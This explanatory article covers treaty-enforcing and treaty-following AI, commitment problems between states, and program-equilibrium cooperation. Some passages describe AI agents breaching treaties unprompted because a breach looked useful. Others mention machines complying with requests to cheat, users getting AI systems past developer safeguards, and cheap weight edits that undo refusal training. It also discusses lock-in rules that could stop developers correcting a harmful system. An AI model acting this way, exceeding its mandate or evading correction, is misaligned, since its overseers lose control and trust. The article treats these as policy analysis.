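# Treaty-Enforcing AI Systems and Code-Based Commitments Between States

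## Why would rival states want a machine to enforce their agreements?

Treaty-enforcing AI is a proposed AI system that would judge whether states comply with a treaty and would apply, or trigger, consequences the parties agreed on in advance. No state has built one. It is one of a few ideas for using software to make promises between governments more believable. It is meant to address an old problem in international politics, in which two governments may both prefer a deal to a conflict but fail to make one because one cannot trust the other to keep it once interests or power change. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they call a promise that others have good reason to believe a credible commitment.

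Courts and police are the main enforcers of agreements inside a country. A builder and a client who distrust each other can still sign a contract, because a judge can order whoever breaks it to pay. The courts that hear disputes between states are weaker. The International Court of Justice in The Hague hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no force of its own to carry out a judgment. The winner can ask the UN Security Council to act, but any of the five permanent members can veto action, as the United States did in 1986 after losing a case to Nicaragua. Theorists call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a higher authority rather than disorder.

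### From the security dilemma to war

Under anarchy, even states satisfied with the status quo feel insecure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a standard account of why, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid a rival's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a fleet, Britain saw it as a threat. Jervis thinks the British were half right, since Germany did intend the fleet as an instrument against Britain, but the Royal Navy was also an instrument of coercion, whether or not Britain meant it as one. He adds that leaders who sincerely support the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to keep supporting it.

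The security dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments that foresee the expense of a war do not agree on terms that would spare them both. Suppose they are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

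In the general version, the prize is worth 1. If state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, then A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers to let A have any share below p + c_B. The gap between those limits, called the bargaining range, exists whenever fighting is costly, if the states can divide the prize and do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

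Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a peaceful bargain. One is that each government has private information about its forces and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it, since bluffing can bring gains in the bargaining. In 1904 Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff, whose side had far better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had no good way to correct the Russian mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of the army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

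The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between governments that know everything about each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Large advantages to striking first put states in the same position, and disputes over strategic territory can too. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to cede some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the gain to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A declining state may also attack a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

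Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that all of these cases share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. He also argued that disputes over a prize nobody can divide, such as a throne, are commitment problems, though Fearon had listed them separately. Rivals could draw lots for a throne at the same odds a war would give them and avoid the damage of fighting, but the loser might not honour the draw.

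### A worked example

Two states, A and B, have a prize worth 1 to divide this period and another worth 1 next period. If they fight now, the winner takes both prizes and each side loses 0.1. A would win with probability 0.7, so war now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A and 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B. But B is growing, and by next period A's chance of winning will be only 0.3.

B would like to give A enough to prevent an attack, but the most it can give up today is all of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow, A will get only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so B can offer 0.2, keep 0.8, and expect A to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A. Because war is worth 1.3, A attacks, although both governments know that the fighting will waste 0.2 out of a total of 2.

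Suppose instead that an enforcer can guarantee A 0.4 of tomorrow's prize.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, with B free to set tomorrow's terms | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Peace, with A guaranteed 0.4 tomorrow | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With the guarantee, both states do better than they would in war, and any guarantee between 0.3 and 0.5 would have the same effect. B gains from the guarantee even though B is the state it restrains. B cannot get the 0.8 that an unrestrained peace would give it, because A would go to war rather than wait for that.

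The example assumes, as Fearon's model does, that the rising state sets tomorrow's terms. If A could make the final offer instead, it could secure 0.4, since B would get only 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, and peace would survive without an enforcer. Under Powell's stricter condition, war follows, whoever makes the offers, when the amount the rising state can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus that peace would save. In the example it grows by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, and peace saves 0.2, so the condition is not met. If A's chance of winning tomorrow fell to 0.1, B could secure 0.8 by fighting, the growth would be 0.3, and A would attack under either bargaining rule. The enforcer's job would also be harder, because it would have to restrain B, which would rather fight for 0.8 tomorrow than honour a guarantee that leaves it 0.6.

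Powell also gives a long-run version for patient states. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning is enough to make the other side fight.

It is less clear how much of history fits this pattern. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not have convincingly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Berlin much more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. The Second World War fits better. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims during 1939 and fought because of what it had learned. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon traces the Allied demand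 for unconditional surrender largely to a belief that no deal with Hitler would be enforceable. He concedes that many long conflicts do end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if neither side can trust any settlement.

### How states keep treaties today

States keep many agreements without an enforcer, largely through reciprocity, where each side complies because the other would otherwise stop. Jervis argues that reciprocity works best when a state can survive being cheated but would suffer badly in the long run if cooperation broke down. It fails for the gunslingers because the one who is killed cannot retaliate, and in the two-period example because there is no third period in which A could punish B.

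Fear of losing its reputation can lead a state to keep a promise. B gains 0.2 by breaking a promise to leave A 0.4 (it keeps 0.8 rather than 0.6), so any penalty above 0.2 would give it reason to keep the promise without an enforcer. Patell and Guest (2026) looked for such penalties in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI. A government can make its promise publicly, so that breaking it would bring disgrace at home and abroad, but they doubt that the disgrace would be large enough to deter a government that could gain dominance. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially when the country seems to benefit. Other states can hold a government to account only if they will still have the means to do so later.

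Domestic courts can also enforce some treaties. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and American courts can apply some of them directly. Others have no effect in those courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, and Congress can override a treaty at home with a later statute. Domestic enforcement is useful protection for an investor or an extradited suspect, but a rival state would be unwise to stake its survival on it.

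These supports are weakest when the balance of power shifts quickly, which is why the subject has attracted people who study AI. Patell and Guest describe how one country might get powerful AI well before the others, leading the others to consider preventive action while they still can. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a rival that merely believes in it could be tempted to act. They also describe a "type shift" problem, close to Jervis's point about successors. A government that is sincerely restrained today may want different things once dominance is within reach. Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is among the more alarmed, and argues that both of Fearon's causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

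### Three ways to supply the missing guarantee

An enforcer in the ordinary sense does both verification, which means finding out whether a party complies, and enforcement, which means preventing a breach or imposing consequences for it. Arms control has far more experience with verification than with enforcement. The treaty proposal *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the START agreements between Washington and Moscow as a precedent, on the grounds that countries do not want to take one another at their word. START inspectors could count missiles but had no power to do anything about one that should not have been there.

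If two states each prefer restraint as long as the other is restrained, verifying compliance may be all they need. But verification would achieve nothing in the two-period example, because A already knows what B will do tomorrow, and B will do it openly.

The proposals come in three forms, and each would deliver A's 0.4 in a different way.

Treaty-following AI is a state's own AI agent, built to obey its government except where an order would breach a named treaty. If B's army and ministries depended on such agents and a future leader of B ordered them to seize more than 0.6, the agents would not carry out the order. *Treaty-Following AI* presents the idea chiefly as a way to reduce intrusive monitoring. To check that a rival gives its AI systems only lawful instructions, a state would have to watch those instructions, and few governments would let a rival see so much of their military and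 intelligence work. If the state could instead confirm how its rival's agents were built, it would have less need to see their instructions. The guarantee covers only the agents, so B could still break the treaty with soldiers or other software.

A jointly built enforcer is a treaty-enforcing AI that rival states design, train or inspect together and that follows the treaty rather than any one state's orders. It plays the role of the sheriff in the gunslinger example, and of the three forms it bears most directly on the commitment problem. A and B would set it up today, while A is still strong enough to insist on fair terms, and tomorrow it would secure A's 0.4 even if B objected. It could verify compliance as well as enforce the terms. It would also need some real power over B, because a judgment that B can ignore leaves A no better protected than before.

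A disclosed decision procedure is the rule, program or model by which a state will decide how to act, shown to a rival so that the rival can predict what the state will do. B would show A the procedure that will divide tomorrow's prize 60 to 40. Disclosure addresses private information about intentions. Research on program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read one another, examines when disclosure can support cooperation. Disclosure helps with the commitment problem only if B cannot quietly replace the procedure once it is stronger. It would not have helped Japan in 1904 either, because Japan needed to reveal its strength and its war plan.

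### Causes of war that would remain

An enforcer can hold states to terms only once they have agreed on them, and private information can hinder agreement. Suppose A wrongly believes its chance of winning today is 0.9. It values war at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, and it will accept nothing below a guarantee of 0.7 tomorrow. B, which knows the true odds, will concede no more than 0.5. No guarantee satisfies both, however reliable the machine enforcing it. Disclosing B's procedure might show A how B intends to behave, but A's error is about the strength of the two armies.

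Fearon also set aside two explanations that he considered important in practice: some leaders misjudge or ignore the harm war does, and others enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Either kind of leader may refuse to sign, or may sign and then look for a way around the machine.

Powell describes another cause of war, which involves no broken promise. A state that must stay armed forever to deter an attack may find that this costs more than the expected cost of one war to remove the threat. An enforcer would ease that pressure only if both governments trusted it enough to cut their forces. A government that kept its whole army in case the enforcer failed would still have to pay for that army.

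## What exactly has been proposed, and by whom?

The proposals differ most in how much a government would have to give up. The most modest would let each state keep its own weapons and AI systems and change only what those systems will agree to do. The most ambitious would have rivals hand their weapons to an AI system they had trained together. Intermediate proposals include putting valuable assets at risk, building weapons that cannot start a war, and developing AI in a shared laboratory.

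### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Maas and Olasunkanmi, extends an idea from domestic law to treaties. O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to act illegally. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states negotiate and sign an "AI-guiding treaty" that their agents would consult. Each state would still own and run its own agents.

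The article raises the concern that ordinary AI agents would make treaties less reliable than they are now. An agent built only to serve its government might break a treaty without orders because the breach looked useful, and a rival could not tell whether a minister had asked for it. Human officials may refuse an unlawful order or leak it to the press, and they may fear prosecution or foreign sanctions, whereas software has no career or bank account to lose. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

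A treaty-following agent would check the treaty before accepting a goal or acting on it. It would write out its reasoning, look for provisions that the action might breach, and consider plausible readings of them. If the text was unclear, it could turn to other rules of international law or to the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty and refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level. A full legal analysis of every action would take a lot of computation, so agents might reuse stored reasoning from similar cases or consult other agents that specialise in law.

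Because software can read long documents quickly, the treaty could be far more detailed than usual. It could set rules for individual military bases, data centres or undersea cables, and include rules that take effect only if some future technology appears. But diplomats would still have to negotiate all these rules, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions.

The design enforces the treaty only by having agents refuse to violate it. If an agent violates it anyway, the other side has the usual remedies, such as ceasing to comply itself. The law on whether a state is responsible for its agents' acts is unsettled. The injured side would also have to detect the breach. It would soon notice if a promised transfer of technology didn't arrive, but it might struggle to trace a cyberattack to a particular agent, and forbidden research inside a closed government network could go unnoticed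 for much longer.

The claim that built-in limits would make inspection less intrusive is only partly convincing, because a rival would also have to know that nobody had altered the agents since they were built. The parties could publish the treaty text and the agents' standing instructions, but the article concedes that proving the agents actually run on them is a new verification problem. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Each state would hold its own agents' weights and could alter them after an inspection, so a single inspection would give little assurance. Inspectors might also have to look across the whole government, because a treaty covering only some ministries would leave others free to do the forbidden work.

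The article describes today's agents as too brittle and unreliable to use this way. Its proposal concerns more capable agents, which it predicts will arrive in the near to medium term.

### Putting something at stake

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the United States alone gains a "decisive strategic advantage" from AI, meaning it could get its way against any rival and keep that position indefinitely. They look for ways the United States could convince rivals that it would show restraint.

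Some of the options are fairly ordinary political measures. The US government could have respect for sovereignty written into the documents that define how American AI models should behave, appoint officials known for restraint, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike (an attack designed to prevent or cripple retaliation). The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 bill that never passed defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, though several together might be enough.

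Washington could also try to prove its good intentions by spending heavily in advance. Such unrecoverable spending, which economists call a sunk cost, can make a threat more believable, as when a government pays to mobilise its army in a crisis, but it does not help to show restraint. Suppose that a preventive war would cost the United States 3, that dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive American government and 0 to a restrained one, and that peace without dominance is worth 0 to both.

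| What the government does | Value if restrained | Value if aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives no reassurance, and the rival attacks | −3 | −3 |
| Spends 2 in advance, then keeps its promise | −2 | −2 |
| Spends 2 in advance, then seizes dominance | −2 | 8 |
| Accepts a penalty of 12 for a breach, then keeps its promise | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a penalty of 12 for a breach, then seizes dominance | −12 | −2 |

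A restrained government would spend up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 13, because it expects to gain 10 instead of losing 3. The rival learns nothing from the payment, since the government it fears would be even more willing to make it. The payment also gives the government no reason to keep its promise, because the money is gone either way. Commitments to spend in future years have the same weakness if the money is due however the government behaves.

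In Patell and Guest's model, by contrast, a penalty that falls only on a breach restrains an aggressive government if it is at least as large as the value of dominance, which is 10 here. The rival still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both kinds would keep the promise. The difficulty is finding a penalty that large.

Under one proposal, escrow, an independent third party would hold valuable assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest instead suggest placing AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans would use the chips remotely while the promise lasted, and the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

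It is hard to say how many chips would be enough. Today's fortunes might be trivial in an economy transformed by AI, so the paper suggests a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of prized historical artefacts, which AI would not make more plentiful. A country able to crush its rivals might also be able to take its chips back by force. If the host were ready to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. The host would also need monitoring, because a country allowed to keep the chips after a breach has a reason to allege one.

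Under automatic degradation, if sensors found evidence of an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important assets inside the United States, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, a participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

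The Council could stop that process, and it is not obvious whether a machine should also allow an override. An override might let a powerful violator escape, but without one, a false alarm or a rival's spoofing could shut down military systems in a country that had done nothing wrong. The United States could also build new AI systems without the switch. The mechanism could treat any attempt to do this as a breach, but it would then have to detect secret development programmes as well as attacks.

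### Taking the option away

A government can still break a promise backed by penalties if it is willing to accept them. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. One version would remove dangerous abilities from AI systems, such as designing new weapons. Another would leave the abilities in place but have the systems refuse to use them, even at the government's request. This second version is close to treaty-following AI with a single, very important rule.

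Tom Davidson has a related plan for the "middle powers", the countries caught between the United States and China. They would keep as much economic and military leverage as they could while AI was improving rapidly, chiefly by securing access to the best systems. He thinks they should be willing to turn to China if the United States did not offer enough. They would then use their leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refused to help either country disempower them. Davidson thinks the leverage might be enough by itself and treats the refusal as a backup. His plan has the advantage of giving a leading state a reason to accept the restriction, since others would still have something it wants.

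Patell and Guest acknowledge that such guarantees are far off. Users already get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. A rival would have to believe both that the systems it knew about were safe and that no others existed. Ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons without its help.

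An AI system that enforces a treaty might also help build a successor that would not. The paper considers a rule under which each system would assist only with successors that carry the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to make behaviour last reliably through many generations of AI. A method for doing so might prevent developers from correcting a harmful system, and it could make bad principles permanent.

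Drexler's 1987 proposal for active shields applies the idea to weapons. These systems would have built-in limits on their offensive use, and the strictest kind could fire only after detecting an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent an unauthorised person from launching them, but those locks restrain individuals rather than the military as a whole.

For shields to reassure a rival, they would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, because adding restricted missiles does not make the unrestricted ones less dangerous. The rival would also need to know that nobody could remove the limits or build replacement missiles without them. Each side would also have reason to argue for firing conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler limit might avoid some of these problems. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only have to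 detect its location, whereas a shield would have to determine who had started a war.

Patell and Guest say it seems very unlikely today that the United States would accept escrow, shields or automatic degradation, and far from obvious that it should. Their best argument is that a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose the rival would lose 3 units in a preventive war and 30 if the United States crushed it. It would attack only if it put the chance of being crushed above 10 per cent. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it, the overall risk is 15 per cent. Halving the chance that Washington would use its advantage lowers the overall risk to 7.5 per cent, and the rival no longer wants to attack. The numbers are invented, but measures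 too weak to restrain a determined aggressor could still prevent a war in this way. The measures might also only need to be temporary if the rival expects to catch up.

### A shared laboratory

A country has less to fear from a rival if it never falls behind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging one of the most successful American AI developers with one of the most successful Chinese ones, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single laboratory, possibly named "OpenSeek". Both governments would fund the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would split inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models, roughly equally.

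They prefer this to disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses its benefits for medicine and science. Software, unlike a missile, can also be copied for almost nothing, so the leading country could let the other catch up at once.

The laboratory would address the shift in power that causes the commitment problem instead of enforcing terms after the shift. In the earlier two-period example, if state A's chance of winning stayed at 0.7 instead of falling to 0.3, A could secure 0.6 of tomorrow's prize by its own strength. Peace would then be worth up to 1.6 to A, compared with 1.3 for war, so A would not need an enforcer.

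Goldstein and Salib accept that a simple promise to share models would not be credible, since either country could keep a better one secret. They therefore propose making the laboratory the best in the world, with the top researchers, the most computing power and both governments' AI investment. But each government would have to keep sending its money and talent there, and it could break that promise too. Goldstein and Salib do not name a penalty for doing so.

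Dividing the computing power may be the hardest part. If the partnership collapsed, each side could leave with the same model, so neither would immediately gain a lead in software. But a country with far more chips could still run far more copies of it. Goldstein and Salib consider the equal split perhaps their most ambitious condition, and they do not explain how either government would check it.

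### An enforcer with weapons of its own

In the most ambitious version of a jointly built enforcer, AI systems acting for rival governments would negotiate a settlement. Each side would give up its military power in return for a guaranteed share of what they were competing over. The AI systems would then train a successor together to control the weapons and apply the agreed rules. The successor could stop a breach by force, and the violator would have no army to resist it.

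There are partial precedents for states creating a power above themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of their common defence, and European Union members gave up some sovereignty in exchange for rules that also bind the other members. Neither involved rival nuclear powers disarming, and the American states later fought a civil war over whether any of them could leave.

Governments with opposed aims can still reach a deal. If two governments both wanted the whole of an indivisible prize, they could hold the kind of lottery Powell described, and an armed enforcer could make the loser honour the result. This reasoning fails if a government values its rival's suffering for its own sake, because it then wants some of the damage that war does.

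If governments forbade their AI systems to bargain with one another, leaders could still negotiate in person or use other systems. Trust is a more serious problem, because reading a model's weights does not reveal everything it will do, one side might sabotage the joint training, and the tools used to check for sabotage would also need checking. Supporters of the idea reply that the rivals could hold the weights in joint custody and inspect each other's systems, and that the enforcer only has to be better than the alternative.

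The two-period example shows roughly how reliable the enforcer would have to be. War is worth 1.3 to A, and peace is worth 1 today plus whatever A receives tomorrow. If the enforcer works, A gets its guaranteed 0.4. If it fails but A has kept its army, A can still secure 0.2. A would then accept an enforcer with only a 50 per cent chance of working. Disarmament is the main attraction of an armed enforcer, but if A has handed over its weapons and failure leaves it with nothing, the chance must be at least 75 per cent.

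By the time a treaty-enforcing AI was possible, leaders might already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, and those systems could explain to them why the deal was a good one. This might well persuade leaders to trust the treaty-enforcing AI, but it would not show that their trust was justified, because a leader who cannot judge one AI system's advice is poorly placed to judge another system that it recommends.

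An agreement could start small and grow as parties that had settled one dispute found it worthwhile to settle others. It might also become permanent, on terms that reflect who was strongest when they bargained.

Timing is another problem. Faster progress in AI gives governments more reason to negotiate, but it also makes the balance of power shift faster. A government that expects to fall hopelessly behind within months may attack before anyone has trained an enforcer. The proposal works only if governments become able to make such deals before one of them decides to attack, and there is no strong reason to assume they will.

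### What governments have taken up

Governments have shown more interest in using AI to verify compliance with treaties than to enforce them. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer an AI verification system for it. The Convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance. A trusted system for detecting violations would fill part of that gap, though governments would still have to decide how to respond.

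On military restraint, Patell and Guest point to a provision in the American defence bill for fiscal year 2026 that would create a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI. Its duties would include proposing safeguards against the misuse of advanced systems. They suggest the committee could reaffirm respect for other countries' sovereignty or reject first strikes that rely on powerful AI. Either statement would be a public promise that Washington could later withdraw.

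## Can states cooperate by reading each other's decision procedures?

Suppose two rival states must decide at the same time whether to hold back a new weapon. A state that holds back loses 1, and its rival gains 3. If both hold back, each therefore gains 2, and if neither does, both get 0. Deploying the weapon leaves a state better off by 1 whatever its rival does, so two self-interested governments will both deploy, although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and they call holding back "cooperating" and deploying "defecting".

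When governments disclose their decision procedures, each submits a program that will make its choice, and each program can read the other before either acts. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither government could do better by changing only its own program.

### Programs that look for a copy of themselves

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two players who submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. This works because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions, so one program can read another's text and compare it with its own.

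When both governments submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each side earns 2. If one government switches to a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects too and the government that switched earns 0. Any other replacement also makes the rival's program defect, so none can earn more than 0. In the ordinary game a state can defect while its rival cooperates, but here it can't defect without changing the text its rival's program reads.

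The program's weakness is that it compares wording and ignores behaviour. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the original program will defect against a copy of itself with one extra comment, a note to programmers that the computer skips. Two governments' programs would have to match character for character, and a routine security patch on one side could lead both to deploy. The governments would also have to negotiate the common text first, which is much of the work of negotiating a treaty.

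### Programs that look for a proof

A sturdier program would try to predict what its rival will do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that search for proofs about each other. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for the proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs as statements about numbers.

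FairBot cooperates only when it has proof that its rival will cooperate too, so no rival can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though it is harder to see why. Each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on what the other can prove about the first. Both proof searches succeed despite this circularity because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

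The notation □P means "the system can prove P". By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), it can prove P. Let A mean "the first program cooperates" and B mean "the second program cooperates". The two programs' code guarantees that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Let P be the statement that both cooperate, A ∧ B. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose the system can prove P. Then it can prove each half of P, which gives □A and □B.
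2. Since □B holds, the first program cooperates. Since □A holds, the second does. So P is true.
3. The first two steps rely only on the programs' code and on elementary facts about proofs, so the system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The theorem's proof uses a sentence S that means "if the system can prove this sentence, then P", or S ↔ (□S → P). Suppose the system can prove S. Then it can prove □S → P, and it can also prove □S, because it can check its own proof of S. It can therefore prove P, and since □P → P, P is true. This reasoning establishes □S → P, which is equivalent to S. The system can follow the same reasoning, so it proves S and then, as above, P.

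A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch extended the theorem to programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length, and two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The programs don't have to be identical. For example, adding a comment to one doesn't change what can be proved about its behaviour.

But the program's default matters a great deal. A government might prefer a more generous rule that cooperates unless it can prove that its rival will defect. Two programs with this rule will defect against each other if they search far enough, because the four steps work just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate". The generous rule also does badly against a program that defects unless it can prove that its rival will cooperate. That pairing was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti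 and colleagues, 2026) showed that the generous program cooperates and loses 1, while its suspicious rival defects and gains 3. Giving a rival the benefit of the doubt leads to a worse result in both cases, even though it sounds like the more peaceful policy.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what its rival will do by simulating it. But if both programs do this, the simulation never finishes, because each program simulates the other simulating it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple program that avoids this problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its rival. Otherwise, it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies what the simulated rival does.

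When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations, each with probability ε of being the last. The last simulation cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back up the chain until both real programs cooperate. The chain runs for 1/ε steps on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05.

To see why a rival would want to cooperate with this program, suppose the rival cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The rival gains 3 whenever that happens and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so on average it earns

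3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + p[3(1 − ε) − 1].

If ε is below 2/3, the last bracket is positive, so the rival gets a higher payoff the more often it cooperates, and its best reply is to cooperate every time. If ε is above 2/3, Oesterheld's program cooperates so often regardless of what the rival does that the rival does better by defecting.

| ε | Rival never cooperates | Rival cooperates half the time | Rival always cooperates |
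| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2 |

This program ignores differences in wording and doesn't need to prove anything, but it lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation because it cooperates with probability ε even against a rival that always defects. If ε is 0.05, the average loss in this game is only 0.05, but a government might not accept a 5 per cent chance of standing down its defences when facing an attacker.

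The method can also fail to terminate with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that with three players each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. The programs can avoid this by using a shared source of random numbers, so that they all stop simulating at the same point. The United States, China and Russia, for example, would need a source that all three trusted.

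### Disclosure does not choose the deal

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, known as a folk theorem. Every player has a security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the weapons game this is 0, since a state can always defect. If the two sides could produce a pair of payoffs by their choices in the original game, including random choices, and each side gets at least its security level, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. Both programs contain the agreed plan and an instruction to punish a rival whose program text differs from their own.

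This allows some very unequal deals. Suppose the plan has state A cooperate 40 per cent of the time and state B cooperate always. A earns 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 on average, and B earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. B can't do better by submitting a different program, because A's program would then defect and B would get at most 0. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a state whose rival always defects can do no better than defect itself.

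Kalai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2010 for commitments of any kind. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains, a one-sided promise to cooperate can't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because it gives the rival no reason to cooperate in return. Kalai and colleagues therefore let each side make its commitment depend on the other's or play without committing. In two-player games, the equilibria again include every feasible outcome that gives each side at least its security level.

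The earlier example of a declining state A and a rising state B has the same problem. A could disclose a procedure under which it attacks today unless B's procedure will leave A some minimum share of tomorrow's prize. Any share between 0.3 and 0.5 is better than war for both states, so any of them can be an equilibrium. If A's procedure requires 0.5 and B's leaves A only 0.3, they will go to war even though each fully understands the other's plans. Each would also like to publish first and leave the other to accept its terms or fight.

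Some evidence suggests that good outcomes might prevail. Duclaux and colleagues found the equilibria among eight short programs, using the same payoffs as the weapons game. In one group of equilibria, everyone cooperates and earns 2. In another, both players cooperate 11/18 of the time and each earns 1.5. In the third, everyone defects and earns 0. The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common, and every population they sampled ended up cooperating fully. But this kind of evolution depends on testing each program against many others and discarding the failures. Two nuclear powers would make their choice once, or a few times, and could not withstand many failures.

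### Sharing secrets on conditions

Programs that can read each other might also help with Fearon's other cause of war, private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied programs that disclose private information only if the rival's program will use it in an agreed way. They proved a folk theorem showing that, under certain conditions, the two sides can do as well as if both had known the facts from the start.

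In the earlier case where A wrongly put its chance of winning today at 0.9, no guarantee could satisfy both sides. B's program could offer to show A's program evidence of the true odds, on condition that A's program accepts 0.4 of tomorrow's prize if the evidence holds up. Once A's program has verified the true odds, both sides do better with that settlement than by fighting.

In 1904, Japan could have used a conditional disclosure to show Russia's program its war plan only if that program was sure to respond by negotiating. But the program would also have had to keep the plan from Russia's generals. It would have needed a way to check that the plan was real, because a weak country could write an impressive one. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises the more basic objection that both sides would have to reveal their models' source code, which may be impractical.

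### What language models do in these games

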